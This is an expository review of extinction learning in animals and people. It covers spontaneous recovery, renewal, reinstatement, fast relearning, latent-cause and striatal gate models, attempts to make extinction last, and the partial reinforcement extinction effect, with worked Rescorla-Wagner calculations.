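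Pavlov's explanation requires inhibition to fade faster than the excitation it opposes. The Rescorla-Wagner rule can produce both excitation and inhibition if it includes the chamber as a signal. Suppose a tone starts with a weight of 1 as a predictor of shock, and the chamber starts with 0. During extinction both are present, and each time the expected shock fails to come, both weights fall. If they fall at the same rate, they reach 0.5 and −0.5, which sum to 0, so learning stops. The chamber is now a safety signal, as the dogs' jump was, and the tone keeps half its original weight.

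Suppose that during a rest the tone keeps 96 percent of its weight and the chamber keeps only 20 percent. The tone's weight goes from 0.5 to 0.48 and the chamber's from −0.5 to −0.1. The rat's expectation of shock, which is the sum of the two, therefore rises from 0 to 0.38 without any new shock.

| Rests since extinction | Slow excitation | Fast inhibition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
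| 1 | 0.48 | −0.10 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.46 | −0.02 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

In general, if extinction leaves two equal and opposite stores of size S, and after each rest they keep fractions p and q of their strength, the response after n rests is

response = S(pⁿ − qⁿ)

The response comes back whenever p is larger than q, meaning that the excitation lasts longer than the inhibition. If the two fractions are equal, the stores shrink at the same rate and the response stays at 0. This condition is not specific to fear or to brains.

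The example also reproduces the other regularities. Recovery grows with the delay at first but never reaches the original level of 1. At long delays it declines, because the inhibition has gone and only the slow loss of excitation is left. That could be why some people showed less fear after weeks than after a day, although differences between the studies could also explain it. Recovery also shrinks with repeated extinction, because each round erases a little more of the tone's weight. If the rat goes through extinction again after the first rest, the error of −0.38 lowers each weight by 0.19, to 0.29 and −0.29. The response returns at only 0.22 after another rest, and at 0.13 after a third cycle.

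Paskewitz and colleagues built a model of this kind, in which only negative weights decay. They cite an experiment by Hendersen as independent evidence that inhibition fades. Rats learned to fear one signal and that another signal meant safety. After 35 days, they feared the first signal as much as other rats did after one day, but adding the safety signal reduced their fear less than it did in the rats tested after one day. This is good support, because Hendersen measured the loss of inhibition directly instead of inferring it from the return of an extinguished response.

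In Rescorla's design with two signals, the signal extinguished earlier recovers more. The model can't explain this, because safety that comes from the chamber would protect both signals equally at the test. The result suggests that some of the inhibition belongs to the individual signal. *A Neurally Constrained Computational Model of Context-Dependent Fear Extinction Recall and Relapse* (Rajagopal and Polk, 2024) proposes another explanation, in which the chamber suppresses fear through a separate extinction memory for each signal, and the chamber's links to these memories decay with time. A signal extinguished earlier would therefore have lost more of its protection. This second model also predicts less recovery if the experimenter follows the signal with a reward instead of with nothing, because the animal then forms a direct association between the signal and the reward, which the model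 treats as stable.

Paskewitz and colleagues make another prediction that is easy to check. If the response recovers because the chamber's inhibition fades, a delay should matter less when the test takes place in a new chamber, where that inhibition was never available. They knew of no experiment that had tested this.

Hull's fatigue theory is a similar explanation. It holds that rest removes the fatigue but not the learned tendency to hold back, so the response only partly returns. This may explain some of the recovery within a few hours when the response is lever pressing. It explains Quirk's results poorly, because the response was freezing, which takes little effort, and a rat should not need two weeks to recover from that.

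### Time as a change of situation

The response may return even if inhibition doesn't fade. The psychologist Mark Bouton proposed that an animal treats the passage of time as a change of surroundings. An extinguished response often returns when the animal is tested in a different room, an effect psychologists call renewal. A rat tested two weeks after extinction is in the same room, but it is older, it has had different experiences lately and the extinction trials are no longer recent. On this view, the rat still has its memory of extinction, but the conditions that bring it to mind have changed. This fits Quirk's conclusion that the memory persists.

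The proposal is incomplete, because the rat has also moved away from the conditions of training, which are even further in the past. The response will return only if the memory of extinction depends more on context than the memory of training does. Anselme and Güntürkün think it does, because the missing outcome makes the animal look for a reason and notice where it is. But Anderson and colleagues describe the mechanism of spontaneous recovery as less clear than that of renewal.

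Another possibility is that animals weigh their experiences by how recent they are. In the 1990s, Devenport and colleagues proposed a rule of this kind. In a simple version, each experience counts in proportion to one divided by its age. Let g be the number of days between training and extinction, and d the number of days between extinction and the test. If training counts as 1 and extinction as 0, the weighted average at the test is

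expectation = d / (g + 2d)

Immediately after extinction, d is close to 0 and so is the expectation. As d grows, training and extinction become almost equally old and the expectation approaches one half. In Rescorla's first experiment, the gaps for the two signals were about nine days and one day, and both were tested two days after extinction. The formula gives 0.15 for the signal with the long gap and 0.40 for the other, and the signal with the short gap did recover more. Theories in which the extinction learning simply fades don't predict this difference, because it had the same two days to fade for both signals.

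The formula does not easily explain full recovery, because its value never rises above one half after one experience of each kind. But an animal might respond at full strength even when its expectation is only one half, which would make the formula compatible with full recovery. In *Effects of the number and spacing of conditioning sessions on spontaneous recovery*, Papachristos takes the importance of time since training as a sign that animals may remember when things happened and use this to decide whether a signal is worth acting on.

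The response may return because the animal infers that conditions could have changed. Suppose that food in a chamber has a 10 percent chance each day of switching between available and unavailable. An animal that has just found no food should estimate a 10 percent chance that food will be available tomorrow, about 40 percent in a week, and never more than 50 percent. A response based on these estimates would return gradually and incompletely. It should also return sooner in animals that have lived with frequent changes. If recovery were due only to fading inhibition, there would be no reason to expect this difference. The inference requires the animal to keep what it learned in training separate from what it learned in extinction, and *The computational nature of memory modification* likewise rejects the view that extinction is unlearning.

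An inference account also predicts that a sudden change should cause more recovery than a gradual one. An animal whose shocks stop abruptly has good reason to conclude that it is in a new situation and to store what it learns separately, whereas it may revise what it believes about the signal if the shocks become rarer over many trials. *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain* tested a model with this feature in rats, with recovery after a delay as one of the main measures, and found that prediction error helps determine whether the old and new memories stay separate. Paskewitz and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats that still received some shocks early in extinction showed less recovery than rats whose shocks stopped at once, and less than rats that received similar occasional shocks later.

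Paskewitz and colleagues can explain this without inference. In their model, a sudden change draws attention away from the tone and toward the chamber, so the chamber gains most of the inhibition and the tone keeps most of its weight. They also explain why recovery shrinks when experimenters extinguish two signals separately and then present them together. The signals' remaining associations with shock together outweigh the chamber's inhibition, so the rat expects shock again, and when none comes, both associations weaken further. By the same reasoning, three signals together should work better than two, but in an experiment on renewal they worked worse.

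### Returning to an empty food site

Anselme and Güntürkün argue that animals evolved to repeat a response that has stopped working because, outside the laboratory, it often starts working again. After a bumblebee empties a flower, the flower makes more nectar. Elephants, pumas and little egrets also leave places where food has run out and return later. Hummingbirds and bumblebees can remember how long ago they visited a flower and use this to time their return. For such an animal, a lever that has stopped giving food is like a flower that is empty for now. Trying again after a while takes little effort, and trying less each time is sensible if the site is still empty at each visit.

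The parasitic wasp *Cotesia glomerata* shows spontaneous recovery with natural signals. It lays its eggs in caterpillars, which it finds by the smell of the plants they are eating. In *Memory extinction and spontaneous recovery shaping parasitoid foraging behavior*, de Bruijn, Vet and colleagues (2021) let each wasp lay eggs once in a caterpillar on a black mustard leaf. Ten minutes later, some of the wasps spent 15 minutes on a mustard leaf that had caterpillar silk and droppings but no caterpillars. The researchers then released each wasp once in a wind tunnel with a mustard plant and a red cabbage plant at the far end. Wasps tested ten minutes or one hour after visiting the leaf without caterpillars had no preference for mustard, but the preference had returned in those tested after four hours.

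Wasps that had not visited the empty leaf preferred mustard at all three times, which rules out a general change in preference over the four hours. But the effect depended on the plant. Wasps that had learned about red cabbage still preferred it after the same experience with an empty cabbage leaf, so they had no lost preference to recover.

The foraging account fits these results, and de Bruijn and colleagues likewise suggest that finding no caterpillar is reliable information about the present but not about the future. The account is compatible with both fading inhibition and inference, since natural selection could have made the response return when useful through either. But it fits too easily, because someone could tell an equally plausible story about an animal that never went back to a place where food had run out.

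Anselme and Güntürkün therefore propose comparing species. Animals that feed on nectar should show strong recovery because flowers refill. Desert rodents that search for seeds scattered by the wind should show less, because an empty patch is no more likely than any other to have food later. The account would be wrong if the way a species feeds made no difference to spontaneous recovery or to the other ways extinguished behavior returns. Such comparisons are hard to interpret, since a hummingbird and a desert rodent differ in much more than their food. They also suggest building patches that empty and refill into laboratory tasks, which would allow a test within one species. Rats used to a feeder that refills after two hours, for example, should return to an empty feeder sooner than rats used to one that refills after two days.

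## What extinction leaves intact: renewal, reinstatement and fast relearning

An extinguished response can return after a delay. Researchers can also bring it back by moving the animal to another place, giving it the reinforcer regardless of what it does, retraining it briefly, or no longer rewarding what it learned to do instead. These methods reveal more than a delay does about what the animal still knows, because researchers control what changes between extinction and the test.

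### Moving to another place

In 1983, Bouton and King studied renewal, the return of an extinguished response when the surroundings change. They taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with shock, and measured the fear by how much the tone reduced their lever pressing. One group then heard the tone without shock in the same chamber, another heard it in a different chamber, and a third had no extinction. Both extinction groups lost their fear at about the same rate. Back in the original chamber, the rats that had gone through extinction there stayed calm, but the other extinction group was afraid again. Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues add in *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction* that this renewed fear was weaker than the fear of rats that had no extinction.

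Researchers name the designs with three letters, for the places of training, extinction and testing.

| Design | Training | Extinction | Test | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | Place A | Place B | Place A | Strongest renewal |
| ABC | Place A | Place B | Place C | Weaker renewal |
| AAB | Place A | Place A | Place B | Weakest, and sometimes none |

Bouton, Todd and colleagues studied renewal in 32 rats that pressed a lever for pellets on a 30-second schedule, and found it in all three designs (ABA, AAB and ABC). Other laboratories have had less success producing AAB renewal. *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*, a study of rats trained with alcohol or sugar, found no AAB renewal, and found that ABA renewal was more reliable than ABC renewal.

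A change of place can restore an extinguished response almost completely. Bouton (2002), in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, describes an experiment by Crombag and Shaham in which rats pressed a lever for a mixture of heroin and cocaine for ten sessions, then had 20 sessions in which pressing delivered no drug. When rats that had gone through extinction in a different chamber were returned to the first one, they pressed about as fast as they had when extinction began. Because of findings like this, Rodríguez-Lausell, Goold and colleagues (2026), in *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse*, count renewal among the main causes of relapse in addiction.

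Renewal seems to be weaker in people than in rats. In a study by Mystkowski and colleagues, students who feared spiders had one session of gradual exposure to a tarantula, in a room or on an outdoor patio. A week later, about 30 percent of the distress they had lost came back when they met the spider in the other place, compared with about 7.5 percent in the same place. The comparison with rats is imperfect because the students had learned to fear spiders in a third place, which makes this an ABC design.

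### Meeting the reinforcer again

In reinstatement, an extinguished response returns after the animal receives the reinforcer on its own. Rescorla and Heth demonstrated this in 1975 with rats that had learned to fear a tone. They played the tone without shock until the fear was gone, then gave the rats shocks without the tone. When the tone sounded the next day, the rats were afraid of it again, although no shock had followed it since the original training.

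Rescorla and Heth suggested that extinction partly weakens the rat's memory of the shock itself, and that a new shock restores it. If so, it shouldn't matter where the new shock occurs. But Bouton's laboratory found reinstatement only when the rats received the free shocks in the chamber where they later heard the tone. A long time in that chamber afterward without shocks prevented reinstatement. The rats seem to learn that the chamber is dangerous again, and this changes how they react to the tone.

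Bouton compared two tones that caused equally mild fear in rats, one partly extinguished and the other paired with only a few shocks. Shocks in the chamber increased fear of the extinguished tone but not of the other, so fear of the chamber doesn't simply add to fear of any tone. An extinguished signal is unusually sensitive to its surroundings, even when the animal responds to it as it would to a weakly trained one, but the Rescorla-Wagner rule treats the two alike.

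Reinstatement and renewal also depend on partly different brain regions. In *Reversible Inactivation of the Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis Prevents Reinstatement*, Goode, Kim and Maren (2015) temporarily silenced a region that researchers associate with anxiety. This prevented shocks given on their own from restoring fear but left renewal intact. Bouton and colleagues think the anxiety that a dangerous chamber causes may be part of the original training context, in which case reinstatement would be a kind of renewal caused by returning to an anxious state rather than to a room. The result fits that idea, but it also fits the simpler idea that anxiety strengthens any unstable fear.

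### Relearning, and losing a replacement

In rapid reacquisition, an animal relearns an extinguished response faster than it first learned it. In 1992, Napier and colleagues taught rabbits to blink at a signal, extinguished the response and then trained it again. The rabbits relearned significantly faster than rabbits new to the signal learned. The design ruled out the possibility that the response had merely recovered with time or that the reinforcer alone had reinstated it.

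Relearning isn't always fast. After many extinction trials, rats can take longer to relearn fear of a tone than they took to learn it, even when other tests confirm that the original learning survives. Bouton explains both fast and slow relearning by suggesting that recent trials can act as surroundings. Rewarded trials usually follow other rewarded trials during training, while unrewarded trials follow other unrewarded ones during extinction. The first new reward can therefore remind the animal of training and bring the whole response back. This should happen more easily after long training, and it does. When Ricker and Bouton mixed rewarded and unrewarded trials during relearning, rats responded a lot just after a rewarded trial and little just after an unrewarded one.

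Resurgence is the return of an extinguished response when a replacement response stops earning reinforcement. In a 1970 experiment by Leitenberg, Rawson and Bath, rats learned to press one lever for food. The experimenters then stopped rewarding that lever and rewarded presses on a second one. When the second lever also stopped producing food, the rats went back to pressing the first, even though it had produced none since the original training. Similarly, if a teacher has replaced a child's shouting with hand-raising but then stops noticing the raised hand, the shouting may return. Bouton and his colleagues later explained resurgence as another kind of renewal. The rats had learned that the first lever was useless while food was coming from somewhere else, and the context changed when that food stopped.

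### Bouton's argument for new learning

Like Pavlov, Bouton argues that extinction can't have erased everything if the response returns without retraining. Fear increases when the rat leaves the chamber where extinction took place, but it would be equally low everywhere if extinction only weakened the association between tone and shock. In an ABA design, fear might return because the original chamber frightens the rat or reminds it of the shocks. But ABC and AAB renewal show that leaving the extinction chamber can be enough, even when the rat has never been shocked in the place where it is tested. The rat's calm therefore depends on something about the extinction chamber. Bouton infers that the rat learned something new there, that no shock follows the tone, and that the chamber helps it remember this.

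On this view, the tone is like an ambiguous word. Bouton's example is "Fire!", which means one thing in a movie theater and another in a shooting gallery. After extinction the tone has two meanings, and the context, including how much time has passed, determines which one the rat acts on.

If responding returns because the animal fails to remember extinction, a reminder should reduce it. Brooks and Bouton gave rats a brief cue at various times during extinction and presented it again just before the test. The cue reduced both spontaneous recovery and renewal. This is some of the best evidence for the theory, because if extinction had worn off, there would be no reason to expect a reminder of it to work.

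A chamber could also keep the rat calm by acting as a safety signal, as in the example where the chamber's negative weight canceled the tone's positive one. But Bouton and colleagues report that renewal can occur without any evidence that the extinction chamber has become a safety signal or that the training chamber has become frightening. This counts against the simple sum of weights, although it is difficult to show that a chamber has no inhibitory effect at all.

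Training transfers to new places better than extinction does. Bouton thinks this is because of the order of learning, with animals treating the first thing they learn about a signal as a rule and the second as a local exception. Inhibition doesn't seem to be tied to places in general, because a signal that has meant safety from the beginning keeps its meaning when the rat moves. Experiments in which a tone comes to predict a different outcome also support Bouton's explanation. Rats that learned in one chamber that a tone meant food, and then in another that it meant shock, expected food again when they returned to the first chamber. The fear was the exception, even though fear is otherwise hard to get rid of.

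### How much of the original learning survives

Bouton's evidence, like Pavlov's, does not show how much of the original learning survives. Suppose the association between tone and shock has a strength of 1 before extinction, and the rat shows 60 percent of its original fear when it returns to the training chamber. Extinction might have erased 0.4 of the association and added inhibition of 0.6 that works only in the extinction chamber. Or it might have erased nothing and added inhibition of 1, of which 0.4 carries over to the training chamber. Either way, the rat's fear is 0 in the extinction chamber and 0.6 in the training chamber.

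The psychologists Andrew Delamater and Frederick Westbrook favor the view that extinction partly erases the original learning and also adds new inhibition. This view predicts incomplete renewal, which Bouton and King's experiment found, but Bouton and colleagues explain the result by saying that the chambers are similar or that part of what rats learn in extinction is not tied to a place. In *Rethinking Extinction* (2015), Dunsmoor, Niv and colleagues say that no accepted test for erasure exists, so researchers can't settle the matter by showing that a response came back weakly. They add that a memory of a tone and a shock has several parts. Extinction could erase the emotional part, inhibit another and leave intact the rat's knowledge of what kind of event follows the tone.

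Fast relearning is even weaker evidence that the whole memory survived. Suppose an animal responds once its expectation V reaches 0.5, and extinction has reduced V from 1 to 0.4, so that 60 percent of the learning is gone and the animal no longer responds. With ab at 0.2, as before, one rewarded trial raises V to 0.52 and restores the response, whereas a new animal needs four trials. Even pure unlearning can therefore lead to fast relearning, as long as some of V remains. An animal may also relearn faster because it has learned to pay attention to the signal or is used to the apparatus.

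Rescorla found a better way to measure what survives extinction, by testing whether the animal still knows which response earns which outcome. In experiments he published in 1993, he trained rats to make different responses for different foods, then extinguished some of the responses. A rat that has stopped responding can't show much, so he got the responses going again with another reinforcer. He then paired one of the original foods with illness, as in the sugar-water experiment. The rats cut back on the responses that had earned that food, by about as much whether or not those responses had been extinguished. Rescorla also tested signals. A signal for a particular food normally makes a rat work harder at whatever earns the same food, and this effect survived extinction of the signal.

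This is the strongest evidence that a specific part of the original learning can outlast extinction nearly unchanged, but it doesn't rule out the loss of other parts. A rat could fully remember that the handle gave pellets and still have a weaker urge to pull it. The measure could also miss a partial loss, if a weakened memory of the pellets is enough to make a sick rat avoid the handle. Rescorla used food in these experiments, so we can't assume fear works the same way.

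Brain recordings provide evidence for both inhibition and erasure. Dunsmoor and colleagues cite a study of the amygdala in which some neurons kept responding to the tone after the rats had stopped freezing, which suggests that the original memory was still there. But An, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Amount of fear extinction changes its underlying mechanisms*, found mostly signs of inhibition in rats after one extinction session. With repeated sessions, these faded and signs of erasure replaced them. The psychologist Gregory Razran had proposed the opposite order in 1956, with partial erasure first and new learning later.

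The result of An and colleagues is hard to reconcile with some behavioral findings. Bouton cites experiments in which rats still showed renewal after more than 160 extinction trials, and one in which renewal was at least as strong after 100 trials as after 20. The key factor may be spreading the trials over several sessions, or a small surviving part of the memory may be enough for renewal.

### Deciding whether the rules have changed

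Extinction may either add a new memory or change the old one, and latent-cause models try to explain when it does each. These models put the inference account of spontaneous recovery into mathematical form. A latent cause is something the animal can't observe but treats as responsible for what it does observe. For example, a rat might act as though one hidden state of the chamber produces tones with shocks and another produces tones alone. On each trial, it infers which cause is probably active and updates its beliefs about that cause.

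Suppose a rat has come to expect a shock on 95 percent of trials. It gives a 90 percent chance to the old cause still being active and a 10 percent chance to a new one that produces shocks on only 5 percent of trials. The tone sounds and nothing follows. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the new cause is now

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.68

After a second tone without shock, the probability of a new cause is 0.98. Almost everything the rat learns from then on concerns the new cause, and the old cause keeps its association with shock. But if shocks had already become rarer, so that the rat expected the old cause to produce them only half the time, one missing shock would raise the probability of a new cause only to 0.17. The rat would then mostly unlearn the old cause's association with shock.

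This is why gradual extinction should lead to less relapse than a sudden stop. Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, tested this prediction with rats that had heard a tone paired with a shock three times. The next day, each rat heard 24 tones. The standard extinction group received no shocks. The gradual extinction group received shocks with tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so the shocks became rarer. A third group received shocks with tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so they became more frequent before they stopped. The only difference between these two schedules is that one shock comes with tone 13 instead of tone 3. In one experiment, the rats heard the tone again 30 days later. In the other, they received two shocks without the tone and heard the tone again the next day.

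| Percentage of the tone spent freezing | Standard | Gradual | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of extinction, first experiment | 24 | 30 | 27 |
| 30 days later | 28 | 22 | 34 |
| End of extinction, second experiment | 13 | 26 | 23 |
| After two free shocks | 54 | 32 | 56 |

The free shocks restored much less fear in the gradual group. The results after 30 days are less impressive, because the standard group's freezing rose by only four points, which left little recovery to prevent. The gradual group also froze more than the standard group in a test the day after extinction. *Corrigendum* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2021) removed a rat that had no data for the 30-day test and found that freezing had increased overnight in both groups that received shocks during extinction, but not in the standard group. The comparison between the end of extinction and the 30-day test still favored gradual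 extinction. But if gradual extinction had simply weakened the memory, one would not expect fear to go up after a day and down after a month.

The original latent-cause model couldn't reproduce the difference between the gradual and reverse groups, although it had inspired the experiment. Song, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*, built one that could. In their version, before a trial begins, the rat weighs each old cause by

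Σ e^(−k × age of the trial) + b

where the sum covers all earlier trials the rat attributes to that cause. Recent trials count more, and k sets how quickly they lose their influence. The constant b keeps every old cause possible. A new cause gets a fixed weight. The rat multiplies these weights by how well each cause explains the tone and the presence or absence of shock, and then updates its belief about the active cause with the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

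Just after standard extinction, the safe cause has many recent trials in its favor. After a month, the sums for both causes have shrunk to almost nothing, leaving each with b. The dangerous cause is then about as likely as the safe one, so fear returns. A free shock brings fear back because the dangerous cause explains the shock better than the safe one does.

Song and colleagues needed further assumptions to separate the gradual and reverse groups. Their simulated rats learn faster from a shock than from its absence, and after each session they keep only the most likely explanation of it. With these assumptions, the model puts training and gradual extinction under one cause and uses two causes for the other procedures. It reproduces which groups freeze more, but not how much they freeze. Song and colleagues also adjusted the model's parameters to match these experiments, so the fit shows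 only that a latent-cause explanation is possible. The attention model of Paskewitz and colleagues explains the 30-day result without latent causes.

Later experiments with rats have mostly supported the effect. In *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, groups of eight rats learned to fear a tone paired with a shock of 0.8 milliamps. For some rats, the shock then dropped to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 milliamps over three days before it stopped. Two weeks later, these rats froze less than rats whose shocks had stopped abruptly. A second experiment found no significant difference in recovery until the rats received a shock without the tone. The same weak shocks in a scrambled order didn't have this benefit, so the gradual decrease matters, not just the weakness of the shocks. However, Gershman and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with rabbits in which the response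 recovered even though the reinforcer had gradually become weaker.

The evidence in people is thin. Shiban, Wittmann and colleagues (2015), in *Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement*, studied 31 volunteers who had learned that a picture of a spider or scorpion came before a blast of air, and reported less return of fear after gradual extinction. *The effect of gradual extinction training on the renewal of electrodermal conditional responses* was meant to test renewal and relearning. But continuing to deliver the reinforcer makes extinction harder to complete as well as gentler, and the volunteers in the gradual group were still responding when extinction ended, so there was no extinguished response to renew.

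### A gate that protects old learning

Latent-cause models describe a calculation but not how a brain could carry it out. In *A Computational Model of How Cholinergic Interneurons Protect Striatal-dependent Learning*, Ashby and Crossley proposed a mechanism for learned actions that needs no reasoning about causes. It involves the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps animals learn which action to take in response to a signal. In their model, learning strengthens a connection, w, between neurons that detect the signal and neurons in the striatum that start the response. Other neurons in the striatum normally fire all the time, which blocks the signal like a closed gate. In places where rewards occur, these neurons learn to pause when the signal comes on, which opens the gate. A second connection, v, controls how well they pause.

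Crossley, Horvitz and colleagues (2015), in *Expanding the role of striatal cholinergic interneurons and the midbrain dopamine system*, extended the model to lever pressing. Leaving out the terms that keep w within limits, its rule for changing w after each trial is

change in w ∝ A × (D − D₀)

D is the amount of dopamine the brain releases after the outcome and D₀ is the normal amount, so D − D₀ has the same sign as the prediction error. A is how far the activity of the response neurons exceeds a threshold, or 0 if the activity stays below it.

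When rewards stop, the following happens in the model:

1. The animal still expects a reward, so dopamine falls below normal. With the numbers that Ashby and Crossley used, it stays at its minimum for the first 18 unrewarded trials after continuous reinforcement.
2. Both connections weaken. As v weakens, the gate neurons pause less.
3. Once they stop pausing, the signal no longer gets through. The response neurons fall silent and the animal stops responding, apart from an occasional exploratory press.
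4. A is now 0, so w stops changing, however many more unrewarded trials follow.

The response disappears because the gate has closed, but most of the original learning remains. If rewards return, the animal only has to relearn to open the gate, so relearning is fast. Gate neurons respond to many features of the surroundings, so they can also learn to pause in one room and not in another, which lets the model produce renewal. The model would also explain why hundreds of extra extinction trials do so little, since trials after the gate closes have no effect on w.

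The model predicts that learning can be erased by rewards that still depend partly on the animal's behavior, because they should keep the gate partly open and leave w exposed to change. Rewards that come regardless of what the animal does should let the gate close. *Erasing the engram* (Crossley, Ashby and Maddox, 2013) reports three studies with people that support this prediction. In a later experiment, described in *Increased cognitive load enables unlearning in procedural category learning* (Crossley, Maddox and Ashby), people who had learned to sort images into categories also unlearned the skill if they had to do another demanding task while the feedback was random. This suggests that protecting the old learning takes mental effort, which the neurons in the model don't require.

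Evidence about the gate neurons is mixed. *Distinct spatially organized striatum-wide acetylcholine dynamics for the learning and extinction of Pavlovian associations* reports that their pauses get larger and longer as animals learn that a signal means reward, as the model assumes. The model also trains the gate and the response with the same dopamine signal, but Duhne, Mohebi and colleagues found in *A mismatch between striatal cholinergic pauses and dopaminergic reward prediction errors* that the pauses match dopamine's prediction errors less closely than researchers had thought.

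*Neuronal circuits and physiological roles of the basal ganglia* reviews experiments in which researchers destroyed these neurons in part of the striatum. The rats then learned extinction in a maze better than normal rats, which fits the idea that the neurons protect old learning. But in the model, closing the gate also stops the response, so rats without a gate might be expected to stop more slowly. A better test would be to retrain such rats in the maze after extinction. They should relearn it slowly if the old connection has lost its protection.

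Bouton's theory, latent causes and the gate model all predict that a few rewards during extinction should slow later relearning. Bouton and his colleagues found this in rats when about one in eight extinction trials still brought food. In Bouton's theory, the rewards have become part of the extinction context, so they no longer remind the rat of training. In the other two, the original learning has weakened. Testing the rats in a different place could help separate these explanations, because weakened learning should also produce less renewal. Song and colleagues cite a study in which replacing strong shocks with weak ones during extinction reduced renewal in rodents, which supports the view that the original learning weakens to some extent.

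### Attempts to remove a response for good

One way to try to make extinction last in the treatment of fears is to carry it out in several places. Gunther and colleagues trained rats to fear a signal in one chamber, extinguished the fear in three others, and tested the rats in a fifth. These rats showed less renewal than rats that had gone through extinction in only one chamber. But the advantage shrank when the rats had also learned the fear in three chambers, and people who come to therapy have often learned their fears in several places. In 2006, Bouton and colleagues found no less renewal after extinction in three chambers than in one. Thomas and colleagues later reduced renewal strongly by combining several chambers with a very large number of extinction trials, so the earlier failures may have been due to too little extinction in each place.

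Retrieval before extinction is a more ambitious attempt because it aims to change the original memory. It relies on evidence that recalling a memory makes it unstable for a few hours before the brain stores it again. In 2009, Marie Monfils and colleagues played rats a single tone without shock, waited, and then gave them ordinary extinction. These rats showed less spontaneous recovery, renewal and reinstatement than rats that didn't get the early tone. The early tone was also an extinction trial, so the two procedures differed only in the gap after it. In 2010, Daniela Schiller and colleagues reported a similar effect in people, which was still present a year later.

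Other laboratories have often failed to repeat these results. Chan and colleagues found in 2010 that an early tone could make rats more likely to relapse. A 2016 meta-analysis by Kredlow and colleagues found a small to moderate benefit for fear in people but no reliable benefit for fear in animals. In 2020, Chalkia and colleagues ran a large preregistered replication of Schiller's experiment and found no lasting benefit. They also reanalyzed Schiller's 2010 data and concluded that the original result depended on which participants the researchers had left out. The procedure may work under narrow conditions that nobody has yet identified, but it is not a dependable way to erase a fear.

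Rauhut and colleagues reduced renewal in rats by a method that depended little on the tone. Rats that received shocks and tones separately during extinction showed the least renewal of any group. Rats that received only shocks, in a different chamber, showed as little renewal as rats that had gone through ordinary extinction in that chamber. The rats may have become used to the shock, which would make a tone that predicted it less frightening wherever they heard it.

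A reminder of extinction can reduce renewal, though it isn't meant to erase the original learning. Collins and Brandon repeatedly had social drinkers look at and smell a beer in a distinctive room, until the beer made them salivate less and want a drink less. When the drinkers were tested in a different room, 69 to 92 percent of the lost response returned. Less returned when they rated their urges with the same unusual pencil and clipboard they had used during the exposures.

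## Partial reinforcement: when intermittently rewarded responses last longer

How long a response takes to extinguish depends partly on how regularly it was rewarded. Responses tend to persist longer after partial reinforcement than after continuous reinforcement, which psychologists call the partial reinforcement extinction effect. They test for it by training one group under each schedule, stopping the rewards for both, and comparing how responding declines.

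Partial reinforcement is the norm outside the laboratory. Anselme and Güntürkün cite hunting success rates of 47 percent for peregrine falcons and 30 percent for spotted hyenas.

### Skinner's rats and Humphreys's students

Skinner began using partial reinforcement in the early 1930s because he was running out of food pellets for his rats. He made the pellets by hand, and one Saturday afternoon he worked out that they would be gone by Monday morning. Instead of spending the evening making more, he decided to reward a lever press only once a minute. The pellets then lasted almost indefinitely, and each rat settled into a fairly steady rate of pressing.

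When Skinner stopped the food altogether, four rats that had earned about 100 pellets, one for every press, averaged 86 presses in the first hour of extinction. Another four had similar early training and then earned seven more pellets at intervals, with the presses in between earning nothing. These rats pressed considerably more in 55 minutes of extinction than the first four had in an hour. Their rate of pressing also fell smoothly and slowly, whereas rats trained with continuous reinforcement alternated between fast bouts of pressing and pauses. Skinner thought that the intermittently rewarded rats had already got used to the emotional effect of pressing for nothing. In his experience, no amount of continuous reinforcement produced as many responses in extinction as even a little intermittent reinforcement.

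Skinner used small groups of four rats and was mainly interested in other questions. The effect became well known through an experiment that the American psychologist Lloyd Humphreys published in 1939. Students saw a light and then felt a puff of air on the eye, until they began to blink at the light itself. One group had 96 trials, all with the puff. A second group also had 96 trials, but the puff followed the light on only 48 of them, in an irregular order. A third had 48 trials, all with the puff, and rested while the second group saw the light alone.

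All three groups learned to blink at the light about equally well. When Humphreys then showed the light without the puff, the half-reinforced students went on blinking much longer than either of the other groups. They had received half as many puffs as the students who got one on all 96 trials, over the same number of trials. The smaller number of puffs cannot explain the result, because the students who rested had received just as few. The difference must therefore have come from the 48 trials with the light alone, which ought to have weakened the response.

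In another experiment that year, Humphreys asked students to guess, each time a light came on, whether a second light would follow. Students who had always seen the second light soon stopped predicting it once it no longer came. Those who had seen it on a random half of the trials predicted it more often than before at first, and only later stopped. They may have thought the light was due after several trials without it.

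### Why the result was a puzzle

The persistence of the half-reinforced students became known as Humphreys's paradox, because most psychologists of the time assumed that each reward strengthens a response and each unrewarded attempt weakens it. On that assumption, these students should have stopped blinking first.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule, which came three decades later, turns the same assumption into an equation, so we can calculate how far off the prediction is. Suppose again that ab is 0.2 and that an animal stops responding when V falls below 0.1. If food always follows the signal, V ends up near 1. If food follows half the time at random, each rewarded trial moves V a fifth of the way toward 1, and each unrewarded trial moves it a fifth of the way toward 0. On average, these changes cancel out when

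0.2 × (1 − V) = 0.2 × V

which gives V = 0.5. After the food stops for good, an animal that starts extinction at V₀ has V₀ × 0.8ⁿ left after n trials.

| Prediction of the rule | Food on every trial | Food on half the trials |
|---|---|---|
| V at the end of training | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Share of that V left after five unrewarded trials | 33% | 33% |
| Unrewarded trials until V is below 0.1 | 11 | 8 |
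| Sum of V over the whole of extinction | 5.0 | 2.5 |

Under the rule, the partially rewarded animal should stop responding three trials sooner than the continuously rewarded one. If responding is proportional to V, it should also make only half as many responses before it stops. Experimenters usually find instead that partially rewarded animals respond for longer and make more responses.

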